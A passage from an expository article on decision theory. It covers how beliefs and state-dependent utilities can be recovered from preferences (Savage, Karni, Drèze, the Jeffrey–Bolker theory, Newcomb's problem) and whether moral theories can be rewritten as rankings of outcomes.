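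In any state where the agent's preferences depend on the outcome, rescaling the utilities preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the differences between them. We can therefore learn from the downhearted husband's bets whether a first $50 matters more to him than a second $50 if his wife lives, and likewise if she dies. But we can't learn from them whether $50 matters more to him in one case than in the other. So Savage's conversion recovers a separate scale of values for each state, but not how the scales compare.

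### Two currencies

More than one description can make utility independent of the state, and these descriptions can imply different beliefs. Always choosing such a description therefore may not settle the matter.

The statisticians Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld give an example with two currencies, crowns and florins. A florin is worth half a crown in the first state and two crowns in the second. Suppose the agent gives each state a probability of 0.5, and an extra crown always adds the same utility. A bet that pays one florin in the first state is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 crowns, and one that pays a florin in the second is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 crown. An observer who treats the florin as the constant prize will conclude that the agent considers the second state four times as likely as the first, with a probability of 0.8 for the second and 0.2 for the first.

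Each description uses a utility function that is the same in every state, one for crowns and the other for florins. Because the exchange rate varies between states, the two currencies can't both have a constant value, and the agent's choices don't reveal which one does.

An expected-utility maximiser makes the same choice whichever currency is used. In one example, the first option costs 0.5 crowns in the first state and 2 in the second, and the second option costs 1 crown in either state. Their expected costs are 1.25 and 1 crowns. In florins, the first option costs 1 in either state, and the second costs 2 in the first state and 0.5 in the second. With the florin-based probabilities, the expected costs are 1 and 0.8 florins, so the second option has the lower expected cost in both currencies. Schervish and colleagues use the example to discuss the minimax rule, which ignores probabilities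 and picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. That rule picks the second option if we count in crowns and the first if we count in florins.

### Utility that depends on the act

Baccelli shows that beliefs and utilities may also vary with the act. A manager may dislike hard work but believe that it makes high profits more likely. The manager's probabilities and utilities then both depend on the act. This would usually violate Savage's postulates, but the two effects can cancel.

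In Baccelli's example, an act pays 49, 25 or 1, depending on which of three states occurs. An agent whose utility equals the amount of money, and who gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, values the act the same as a sure payment of 25. So does an agent whose utility is the square root of the amount and whose probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, because the act's expected utility is then 5, the square root of 25.

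A second act pays 2, 2 or 32. The first agent would value this act the same as a sure payment of 8. So would someone whose utility is the base-2 logarithm of the amount and whose probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. We could therefore describe an agent whose utility is always proportional to the amount of money as using square-root utility and optimistic probabilities for the first act, and logarithmic utility and different optimistic probabilities for the second.

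If we allow descriptions of this kind, we can no longer recover the relative sizes of utility differences, even within one state. We could exclude these descriptions by assuming that the agent does not influence the state and that an act affects utility only through its outcomes. But Savage's postulates cannot establish this assumption, just as they cannot establish state-independence.

### Asking about imaginary lotteries

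Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed also asking people to rank lotteries over combinations of a prize and a state, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery specifies the probability of each combination, so the person's own beliefs should not affect the ranking.

Suppose we ask Mr Smith to imagine that his wife has a one-in-three chance of living. He is indifferent between getting $100 if she lives and getting $100 if she dies. Since death is twice as likely in this scenario, the money must be worth twice as much to him if she lives. In his real bets, he is indifferent between $50 on her survival and $100 on her death. The difference in the value of money explains this, so he must think the two events are equally likely.

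*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) gives the general theorem. The theorem assumes that preferences among acts and preferences among the imaginary lotteries both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that they agree about which prizes are better within each state. Together, the two sets of preferences determine the utilities and the agent's probabilities for all states that are not null. The devastated husband remains a partial exception. His answers show that he is indifferent to money if his wife dies, rather than convinced that her death is impossible, but they don't show how likely he thinks it is.

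The probabilities can differ from Savage's even if the agent, like the downhearted husband, satisfies all of Savage's postulates. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* makes the same point about Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, a version of Savage's result that uses lotteries as outcomes.

This method relies on more than choice. We might interpret Mr Smith's answers about the one-in-three scenario as predictions of what he would choose if he had different beliefs, but the full theorem needs comparisons between lotteries that give the states different probabilities. In an earlier version, every lottery gave the states the same probabilities, and the derived beliefs depended on which probabilities the theorist had picked. The full theorem requires Mr Smith to compare, for example, "$100 and the operation has succeeded" with "$0 and the operation has failed", each as a certainty.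 He can surely say which he prefers, but nobody could give him that choice.

### Letting the agent influence the state

Drèze looked for the missing information in choices by people who can affect which state occurs. Baccelli illustrates this with Drèze's example of an archer. If we offer the archer $100 for missing a target, he may miss on purpose, which economists call moral hazard. His willingness to accept the bet is therefore a poor guide to how good a shot he thinks he is.

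Drèze used this influence as a source of evidence. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the archer wins $100 for hitting the target or for missing it. He would like to see the coin land before he shoots, but someone with no influence over the shot would not care about the order. A preference for knowing early therefore shows that the agent expects to affect the state.

Such influence can prevent the rescaling described above. Changing probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2 multiplies the first by 1.6 and the second by 0.4. If the agent can raise the probability of the first state to 0.6 without giving anything up, the same multipliers turn 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.96 and 0.16, which can't be probabilities because they sum to 1.12. We could divide both by 1.12, but we would then have to multiply the utilities by 1.12 whenever the agent used this influence.

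With more than two states, the agent must be able to shift the probabilities in enough different directions for choices to identify both probabilities and utilities. Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, prove that choices then identify the set of probabilities the agent can bring about, and the utilities to the same extent. If the agent's influence is more limited, identification is only partial, and they suggest going back to hypothetical preferences.

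Drèze's method derives values from choice alone, but it can't help with Aumann's case because the husband has no influence on the operation. Baccelli adds that influence may not be enough even when the agent has it. If influence requires effort, the effort can cancel the benefit, as in the example of the three payments. The observer then sees preferences that satisfy Savage's postulates but are compatible with many different beliefs.

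In Karni's later theory, actions also affect what happens, but the agent ranks whole plans. A plan specifies an action and a bet for each piece of information the agent might receive. For example, someone might plan to exercise and buy more health insurance if a blood test shows high cholesterol, and do neither if it doesn't. The exercise affects the chance of a heart attack, and the insurance is a bet on having one.

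We can use rankings of such plans to find which bets have constant utility, instead of assuming it. Suppose an insurance policy pays enough after a heart attack to leave the person as well off as without one. A bad test result then gives the person no additional reason to exercise. With any other policy, the value of exercising would depend on the result. Once we have found policies with constant utility, we can work out the person's beliefs before and after the test.

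Karni describes this as the only complete theory of Bayesian decision making based on choice. But it needs much more data than bets provide, including choices for every possible test result. It also assumes that the person's relative strength of preference between sums of money in a given state of health does not depend on the action or the test result, and that some amount of money could make up for the heart attack. The husband in Aumann's letter might say that no amount could make up for his wife's death, and he can't affect whether she dies. Baccelli argues that when people have no influence over the event, a complete solution always needs preferences that go beyond choices.

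### Asking people what they believe

We could also ask Mr Smith how likely his wife is to survive. If he says her chances are even, we can divide this out of his betting preferences and conclude that money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. This works even for the devastated husband, whose answers about imaginary lotteries did not reveal his probability.

Baccelli notes that economists prefer to infer beliefs from choices partly to make sure these are the beliefs people act on. If we asked Mr Smith, he might tell us what he hopes, or repeat what a doctor said, while betting on something else. Relying on direct questions therefore means assuming that people accurately report the beliefs they act on. It also means no longer deriving values from choice alone, since the beliefs come from what people say.

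### Whether state-independence is a harmless convention

Defenders of Savage can reply that these remedies are unnecessary, because every description that fits the agent's preferences predicts the same choices among acts, so we may as well use the simplest. Wakker and Zank use only the products of probability and utility, with no separate beliefs, and show that these products are enough to update preferences on new information. If we learn that some states have not occurred, we can drop their products and compare acts by the rest.

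This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict bets, but sometimes we want to know the beliefs themselves. In one version of Baccelli's story, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his opinion before she decides whether to have the operation. If he is downhearted, she would conclude by Savage's method that he puts her chance of survival at two in three, when he thinks it is one in two.

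The convention can also lead to wrong predictions. Karni cites work on insurance for people whose precautions affect their risk. An insurer may describe a customer's current preferences correctly but attribute the wrong beliefs and utilities to the customer. When new information requires a different policy, the insurer may offer one that the customer accepts but that no longer gives the customer a reason to take the precautions the insurer expects.

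In Mr Smith's case, the error leads to wrong predictions after some kinds of news but not others. Suppose he and an observer both learn of a test result that is nine times as likely if his wife is going to live. His odds on her survival go from 1:1 to 9:1. Since money is worth twice as much to him if she lives, he now needs $180 on her death to match $10 on her survival. The observer, who wrongly thought his odds were 2:1, updates them to 18:1 and also predicts $180. But if the hospital tells them that her chance of survival is 0.9, and Mr Smith believes it, he still needs $180, while the observer now predicts $90.

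## The Jeffrey–Bolker theory, in which actions and outcomes are both propositions

Savage's agent has beliefs about states, values outcomes and ranks acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey treated all three as propositions. A proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as "it rains", "I go for a swim" or "I get cramp". The agent gives every proposition a probability and a desirability. The desirability measures how much the agent would welcome learning that the proposition is true. An action is a proposition that the agent can choose to make true.

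In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) explains why one might give up the distinction between acts and outcomes. The value of a refreshing swim with friends, which Savage counted as an outcome, depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and to drown as a result. Broome allows that a complete possible world might still count as an outcome, since it leaves nothing uncertain.

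### From outcomes to actions

Let P be probability and U desirability. If X and Y can't both be true, then in Jeffrey's theory

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

"I swim" can come true in two ways, with cramp or without. If we put these in place of X and Y, the formula becomes

U(swim) = P(cramp | swim) × U(swim and cramp) + P(no cramp | swim) × U(swim and no cramp)

where P(cramp | swim) is the probability of cramp given a swim. The same substitution works for any number of possibilities that exclude each other. The desirability of an action is therefore the average desirability of its outcomes, weighted by their probability given the action.

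Suppose the chance of cramp is 0.1, and a swim has a desirability of 5 without cramp and −5 with it. The swim's desirability is then 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 5 = 4. The −5 is itself an average. If one in twenty swimmers with cramp drowns, it could come from a desirability of −81 for drowning and −1 for surviving, since 0.05 × (−81) + 0.95 × (−1) = −5.

We could also have divided the possibilities into drowning and not drowning, and the value of the swim would still be 4. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and considers it essential for any theory that people can apply to real decisions. Savage's formula is guaranteed to give the right answer only if the outcomes specify everything the agent cares about.

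Jeffrey's formula also allows the agent's actions to affect the probabilities of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Different lifespans would be a natural choice of states, and Jeffrey's theory can use them by taking the probability of each lifespan given smoking and given quitting. Savage's theory would need other states, such as the ways the smoker's body might be disposed to react to smoke, because smoking changes the probabilities of the lifespans.

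Going from outcomes to actions is therefore simple arithmetic. Going back would also be easy if we knew the desirabilities as numbers. If swimming has desirability 4, swimming without cramp 5, and swimming with cramp −5, the chance of cramp must be 0.1. But the agent supplies only a ranking. It includes outcomes as well as actions, so it already gives us the order of the outcomes. The remaining question is whether it also determines the probabilities and the sizes of the desirabilities.

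### Bolker's axioms

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved conditions under which a ranking of propositions fits Jeffrey's formula. The title of Bolker (1966), *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, describes the form of the resulting U(A), which is P(A)U(A) divided by P(A), where both quantities add up over mutually exclusive propositions. Two of the axioms are specific to this theory.

Averaging requires that "X or Y" rank between X and Y when the two can't both be true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. The prospect of visiting one or the other must be worse than a sure visit to the Museum of Jurassic Technology and better than a sure visit to the Getty. If the two visits were equally good, the prospect would have to be just as good as either.

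The other axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally likely. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) describes an author, Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal. The journal may accept the paper, reject it or ask for a revision. Either Alice or Bob may handle the paper, but Eve cares only about the decision, so "Alice accepts" and "Bob accepts" are equally desirable. Suppose Eve is indifferent between "Alice accepts or the journal rejects" and "Bob accepts or the journal rejects". She must think the two acceptances are equally likely, because otherwise she would prefer the proposition that includes the likelier acceptance. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result if we replace "the journal rejects" with anything else that is better or worse than acceptance, such as "the journal asks for a revision".

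The theorem also has structural conditions:

- the agent can compare any two propositions that it considers possible, the comparisons never run in a circle, and the ranking has no sudden jumps;
- if the ranking includes some propositions, it also includes their negations and every combination of them with "or", except those that can't be true;
- every proposition can be divided further, for instance according to how a coin lands.

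Because every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, the ranking contains no complete possible worlds. The value of every proposition in it therefore depends on the agent's beliefs. Unlike Savage's agent, this agent does not have to rank acts it considers impossible. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they feel cannot occur.

Impartiality is the less natural of the two special axioms. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome points out that our explanation of the test already assumes that people average desirabilities by probability, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect.

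In his talk *The Logic of Decision*, which shares its title with Jeffrey's book, Bolker (1998) compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles. He also explains the axiom's role in the proof. Averaging alone lets us assign each proposition A an increasing function of a number *x* that equals zero when *x* is A's desirability. Impartiality lets us choose these functions to be straight lines of the form *x*P(A) − P(A)U(A), whose slope P(A) is the probability of A.

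### Different beliefs behind one ranking

Bolker also proved that the numbers are not unique. If P and U fit a ranking, so do

P′ = P(*c*U + *d*) and U′ = (*a*U + *b*)/(*c*U + *d*)

provided that *ad* − *bc* is positive, *c*U + *d* is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities still sum to 1. The new desirability then rises whenever the old one does, so the order stays the same. P′ is still a probability because P and PU both add up over propositions that exclude each other.

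Suppose another author's journal only accepts or rejects, each with probability 1/2, and the author gives acceptance a desirability of 1 and rejection a desirability of −1. Let *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The journal accepts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| The journal accepts or rejects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The journal rejects, or it accepts and a coin lands heads | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
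| The journal rejects | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both sets of numbers rank the four propositions, and all others, in the same order. We could describe the author as thinking the odds are even and caring equally about success and failure, or as fairly confident but dreading rejection. The ranking doesn't even show whether the author thinks acceptance is more likely than rejection.

If this author cares about nothing else, *c* can be any number strictly between −1 and 1, with *a*, *b* and *d* as before. The probability of acceptance can then be anything between 0 and 1.

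This resembles the case of the downhearted husband, because the product of probability and desirability is the same in both descriptions. For acceptance, 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 × 2/3. In the husband's case, any positive probabilities would fit as long as the utilities changed to match, but here the ratio of new to old probability must be a linear function of desirability. If Eve thinks "Alice accepts" is twice as likely as "Bob accepts", every description that fits her ranking preserves that ratio, because the two propositions are equally desirable.

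Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey explain the extra freedom by saying that the ranking in Jeffrey's theory contains less information than the preferences other theories use. Those theories use preferences over gambles that attach any outcome to any state or probability, while in Jeffrey's theory each proposition keeps the probability the agent actually gives it.

### What makes the numbers unique

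If desirability has no upper or lower limit, *c* must be 0, because otherwise *c*U + *d* would be negative for some proposition. The ranking then fixes the probabilities, and it fixes the desirabilities except for their zero point and unit.

Joyce doubts that anyone should have unbounded preferences, because of the St. Petersburg paradox. In its usual form, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss, so the gamble has an infinite expected value. Broome had argued ten years earlier that this gamble attaches artificial probabilities to its prizes, so Jeffrey's agent need not rank it. But Broome also found it unclear what makes preferences unbounded; having no best or worst proposition is not enough.

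Joyce's own remedy is to add a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is that they are true. This ranking must satisfy standard axioms for comparing probabilities, and it must agree with the preferences wherever those determine which of two propositions is more likely. Only one probability function fits both rankings. For example, if the author whose journal only accepts or rejects thinks acceptance and rejection equally likely, *c* must be 0. In general, the preferences and the probability of one proposition that is better or worse than no news are enough to determine the probability function.

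This remedy gives up deriving beliefs from preferences alone, as does asking Mr Smith what he thinks of his wife's chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that economists may have ignored Jeffrey's theory because they want preferences to reveal beliefs. Joyce thinks they should never have expected preferences alone to do this. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely, but no preference would show it.

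### Newcomb's problem

Even if we know all of an agent's probabilities and desirabilities, we may not know how it will rank its actions. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take that box and an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if they expected you to take both.

| Action | The million is there | The closed box is empty |
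|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose you value money in proportion to the amount, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time whichever action you choose. Using Jeffrey's formula:

- taking the closed box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000
- taking both: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Defenders of causal decision theory object that your choice can't affect what is already in the box. If the chance that the million is there is *q*, taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Both calculations assign the same values to the four outcomes but rank the actions in opposite orders.

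Joyce shows that evidential and causal decision theory both use Jeffrey's formula, but with different rules for supposing that the agent performs an action. Evidential decision theorists treat the action as evidence and update all the agent's beliefs on it, including beliefs about the past. Causal decision theorists ask what would happen if the agent acted, and hold fixed whatever the action could not influence. Converting outcome values into a ranking of actions therefore requires one of these rules as well as the agent's beliefs.

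The reverse conversion needs the same information. Suppose an observer sees someone take both boxes, knows that this person values money in proportion to the amount, and wrongly assumes that the person reasons evidentially. The observer must then conclude that the person thinks the predictor is right at most 50.05 per cent of the time, when in fact the person may trust the predictor completely.

Skyrms (1990) recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* how Jeffrey tried to handle such cases without causal concepts. In the second edition of his book, Jeffrey required that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best assuming you have decided on it. Taking only the closed box fails this test because, given that decision, the million is probably there, and taking both boxes would bring in $1,000 more.

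Broome prefers to keep Jeffrey's formula and restrict what we use it for. He considers twins who think alike and must each choose to act nicely or nastily. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Broome accepts that a self-interested twin ought to be nasty, because a nasty twin gets more whatever the other does. But a twin who learns that he is going to be nice should still be pleased, since the other twin probably will be too.

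On this view, Jeffrey's formula measures how good it would be if you acted in a certain way, which need not match what you should choose. "Preferring" an action can mean thinking it would be better if you did it or favoring it as a choice. Asking someone which action they would be happier to hear about may therefore give a different ranking from watching them choose.

### Probabilities for one's own actions

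Jeffrey's agent must also assign probabilities to its own actions, which Savage's agent never does. Isaac Levi objected that nobody can make sense of such probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites replies by Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who argue that these probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

These probabilities don't matter when we compare two actions, because each action's desirability depends only on what is likely given that action. They matter for propositions such as "I swim or I stay at home". If swimming has a desirability of 4 and staying at home has 0, the combination has a desirability of 1 for someone who is 25 per cent likely to swim and 3 for someone who is 75 per cent likely to. Someone with no view about what they will do can't place this proposition in their ranking. Bolker's theorem requires the ranking to include every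 such combination, so we can't leave it out.

Bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities, for the same reason they failed with Drèze's archer. A bet that pays someone $100 for staying at home gives them a new reason to stay at home. A person who is still deciding may also feel that they have to choose what to do, and that predicting their choice is irrelevant.

But people often do have expectations about their own choices and make plans that rely on them. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage of Jeffrey's theory that agents can have beliefs about themselves as well as the rest of the world. The drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the agent seems to assess its own options from a third-person perspective.

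### Finding the outcomes in the preferences

In Bolker's theory no proposition is marked as an outcome, while Savage's theory requires the theorist to list the outcomes in advance. Samet and Schmeidler show how to derive the outcomes from the agent's preferences.

This definition of an outcome begins with Savage's model after the agent has chosen an act. Eve has already sent her paper to one journal, so a full description of the world includes the journal's decision. We then rank events by how pleased she would be to learn of them. An event is an outcome if all more specific versions of it are equally desirable, but some less specific version is better or worse. "The journal accepts" is an outcome because Eve doesn't care whether Alice or Bob accepts the paper, but "the journal accepts or rejects" would be worse news. "Alice handles the paper" is not an outcome, because Eve cares what Alice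 decides.

This ranking has the same kind of freedom as Bolker's. In one of Samet and Schmeidler's numerical examples, either of the following descriptions fits, if we apply the numbers to Eve:

| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Other probability | Other utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Revise | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Reject | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Eve is more optimistic in the second description, but she is more content with a revision and gains less from going on to an acceptance. Samet and Schmeidler prove that all the descriptions that fit a ranking lie along a line from less to more optimistic, and that greater optimism always goes with greater contentment. The probability of a revision is 1/3 in both descriptions because Eve considers a revision exactly as good as no news.

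Samet and Schmeidler choose between the descriptions by looking at what the agent's preferences would be after other acts. If Eve had sent the paper to a second journal, she would no longer care what the first would have decided, so "the second journal accepts and the first would have accepted" would be just as good as "the second journal accepts and the first would have rejected". We could then use Bolker's test to find out which she thinks more likely. Given three axioms that keep the preferences after different acts consistent with each other, a single probability function fits them all, and the utilities are unique except for their zero point and unit.

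In this theory, Eve compares pieces of news after each act and never has to compare two acts. But the theorem covers every act that leaves each outcome possible, so it reintroduces most of the enormous set of acts that Savage required. Its data also come from what people say or feel about news, since Eve can't choose the journal's decision.

### Adding "if" to the propositions

*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) treats Savage's and Jeffrey's theories as parts of a larger one. Bradley's agent ranks both ordinary propositions and conditional ones, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". A Savage act is then a set of conditionals. For example, breaking the sixth egg into the bowl means "if the egg is good, I get a six-egg omelette, and if it is rotten, I get no omelette".

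Jeffrey's formula applies to propositions joined by "or", and a version of Savage's applies to sets of conditionals. If E is an event, the desirability of "if E then X, and if not E then Y" is

P(E) × U(E and X) + P(not E) × U(not E and Y)

The agent values each outcome together with the event in which it occurs, so the outcome's desirability can depend on the state. Bradley can therefore describe a husband who values money less if his wife has died.

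Rankings of conditionals also make the probabilities unique. Consider again the author whose journal only accepts or rejects. Suppose that a prize would raise the desirability of an acceptance from 1 to 1.5, and that helpful comments would raise the desirability of a rejection from −1 to −0.5. In Bradley's theory, the value of a promise that applies only in some event is the improvement it would bring there, multiplied by the probability of the event. If the odds are even, these promises are equally good:

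- "if the journal accepts, I get the prize": 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25
- "if the journal rejects, I get helpful comments": 0.5 × (−0.5 + 1) = 0.25

In the alternative description, where acceptance has probability 0.75, the first promise is worth about 0.14 and the second about 0.33. The two descriptions fit the same ranking of ordinary propositions but rank the promises differently, so asking the author to compare the promises can rule out one of the descriptions.

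Bradley assumes that our confidence in "if X then Y" should equal the probability of Y given X. David Lewis and others proved that this can't hold in general if conditionals follow the same logic and rules of probability as ordinary propositions. Bradley therefore gives conditionals a different logic.

Joyce objects to the assumption, in an earlier version of Bradley's theory, that for any propositions X and Y there is some Z that makes "Y and Z" exactly as good as X. In the swimmer's case, something would have to make drowning as good as a pleasant swim.

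## Promises, fair coins and the rewriting of duties as values of outcomes

Jeffrey's agent can value any proposition, including one about its own conduct. Moral philosophers similarly restate duties about what people do as values of outcomes. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to break promises can count a broken promise as part of a bad outcome. How much of the action we include in the outcome determines whether this always works and whether the values still have any content.

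### Two preferences that simple outcomes can't explain

Clara has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. Five colleagues have each made a promise for the same day and will break it unless Clara covers their shift. She helps her friend anyway. The next week she has time for one phone call. She can remind either one stranger or a group of five strangers, each of whom will otherwise forget a promise, and she calls the group.

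On Saturday Clara chooses five broken promises over one, and the next week she chooses one over five. If an outcome is just a number of broken promises, she faces the same two outcomes both times, so no ranking of them fits both choices.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point about rights, as Brown (2011) recounts in *Consequentialize This*. If your duty were to minimise the number of rights violations, you would have to kill one innocent person to stop someone else killing two. Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which you should not violate even to prevent more violations by others.

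The economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem in 1967. Someone has an indivisible good to give, and two people have equal claims to it. The giver would rather toss a coin than hand it directly to either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a version by Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat for her daughter Abbie or her son Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben than to Abbie, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it directly to either child.

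Suppose Ben's getting the treat has a utility of 10 and Abbie's getting it has a utility of 9. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.5, which is less than the 10 from giving the treat to Ben. No other utilities would make the toss better than both direct gifts, because an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. If the mother valued both outcomes equally, the toss would be exactly as good as giving the treat directly to either child.

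### Writing the action into the outcome

To explain Clara's choices, we can count her own broken promises separately from other people's. Suppose each promise she breaks has a utility of −10, and each promise someone else breaks has a utility of −1.

| Clara's action | Promises Clara breaks | Promises others break | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the shift | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Help her friend | 0 | 5 | −5 |
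| Call the group | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Call the one stranger | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Both of her choices now maximise utility. For the mother, we can distinguish a treat that a child gets as a direct gift from one that the child wins in a fair toss. If the fairness of the toss adds 2, the four outcomes have these utilities:

- Abbie gets the treat as a gift: 9
- Ben gets the treat as a gift: 10
- Abbie wins the treat in a toss: 11
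- Ben wins the treat in a toss: 12

The toss has an expected utility of 11.5, so it beats both gifts.

The general method, which James Dreier described in 1993, is to include among an action's consequences whatever features of the action a moral theory treats as relevant. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, had already examined whether expected value can represent moral theories. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, report that Dreier and Douglas Portmore think the method works for every moral theory, or at least every plausible one. If so, every such theory has a counterpart in consequentialism, the view that an action is right exactly when its outcome is the best available.

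People who reject consequentialism seem to be saying that we should sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical. Dreier wanted to free common-sense morality from this stigma. Portmore adds that two theories can agree about which actions are right and still disagree about what makes them right. For example, Clara may keep her promise because she owes it to her friend, not because she wants the world to contain fewer promises broken by Clara.

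The rewriting often needs more detail than it first appears. The numbers above imply that Clara would break one promise today to stop herself from breaking two next week. If she would actually refuse, the description of the outcome has to include when she breaks a promise as well as who breaks it. Portmore accepts that the ranking of outcomes may have to vary with the time as well as with the agent.

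Clara would also break her promise to prevent eleven other people from breaking theirs. If instead no number would persuade her, Dreier's method gives absolute priority to her keeping her own promises, so that other people's promises matter only when hers are not at stake. This still ranks the outcomes, but the ranking may not fit expected utility theory. Suppose Clara also refuses to take any risk of breaking her promise if she can avoid it by letting five others break theirs. She then violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's third axiom, because no gamble between "nobody breaks a promise" and "Clara breaks hers" is exactly as good for her as "five others break theirs". The gamble is worse if it carries any chance of her breaking her promise, and without that chance it is certain to result in nobody breaking a promise, which she prefers.

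### Which moral theories resist

Brown proves which theories can't come from a single ranking of outcomes. An outcome in the proof is a whole possible world, and each action leads to exactly one, so probabilities don't come into it. A moral theory picks out the right options from any finite set of worlds an agent might have to choose among. Brown calls the theory consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking, the same for everyone, always puts the right options at the top. This holds exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

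- agent neutrality: which options are right does not depend on who is choosing;
- no moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option;
- dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, *y* is never right in a choice that includes *x*.

We recover the ranking from choices between two options, counting *y* as at least as good as *x* if *y* is right when only those two are available. Because there are no dilemmas, this compares any two options. We also need to show that the comparisons are consistent. Suppose *y* is at least as good as *x*, and *z* at least as good as *y*, but *z* is worse than *x*. Then *x* is right and *z* is wrong in a choice between the two, so by dominance *z* is also wrong when all three are available. If *y* were right then, dominance would make *z* wrong in a choice between *y* and *z*, but *z* is right in that choice. So *y* is also wrong when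 all three are available and, by the same reasoning, so is *x*. This leaves no right option, which contradicts the assumption of no dilemmas.

Clara's morality violates agent neutrality. Between a world in which only she breaks a promise and one in which only her friend does, Clara should choose the second and her friend should choose the first. Defenders of the method reply that outcomes can be better or worse relative to each person. Two runners in a race share the goal of winning, though a different result achieves it for each of them, and perhaps everyone shares the goal of keeping their own promises in the same sense.

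Brown objects that this no longer gives one thing that everyone should maximise. What Clara and her friend ought to do fixes a ranking for each of them, but not how Clara's position in one world compares with her friend's in another. Many combined rankings therefore fit these requirements equally well, much as the downhearted husband's bets fixed a scale of values for each state but not how the scales compared.

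Others dispute that duties like Clara's must be agent-relative. *Agent-neutral deontology* (Dougherty 2011) argues that some versions of these duties are agent-neutral. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* defends a form of agent-neutral consequentialism that evaluates outcomes in the first person, as "I break a promise" instead of "Clara breaks a promise".

This dispute affects whether Clara counts as a consequentialist, but it hardly affects whether we can convert her preferences. Brown's proof builds the ranking from one agent's choices and uses agent neutrality only to extend that ranking to everyone else. Conversion can fail for a single agent's morality only if that morality violates one of the other two conditions.

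Absolute prohibitions can create dilemmas. If breaking a promise is always wrong, someone who has promised to be in two places at once has no right option. A complete ranking of finitely many worlds can't reproduce this, because at least one world is always at the top. In Brown's view, leaving some worlds incomparable doesn't help, because an option that is no worse than any other is still one of the best and so should be permissible.

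Dominance fails for theories on which an option can be right without being the best. An example is the theory that an option is right if its total well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative.

| Well-being of the options | Lowest acceptable | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100 and 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80 and 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the first choice, the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. In the second, the option worth 80 is right, even though the option worth 100 is still available.

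Brown gives another example from Theodore Sider, whose theory lets people sacrifice their own well-being. Under this theory, an option is right if it maximises either everyone's total well-being or the total for everyone except the agent. If you can give one unit of well-being either to yourself or to someone else, both options are right. If you can also give one unit to each of you, giving one only to yourself becomes wrong, but giving one only to the other person is still right.

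Brown thinks it is good for consequentialism that some theories can't be rewritten in its terms, because this means that the view has content. But the proof assumes that any agent could face a choice among the worlds in any set. Brown concedes that if we allowed only realistic choices, the worlds Clara could choose might never be ones that her friend could choose, and agent neutrality would then rule nothing out. Dominance could likewise rule nothing out if each world included facts about which alternatives were available, because each world could then appear in only one choice.

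### The charge of emptiness

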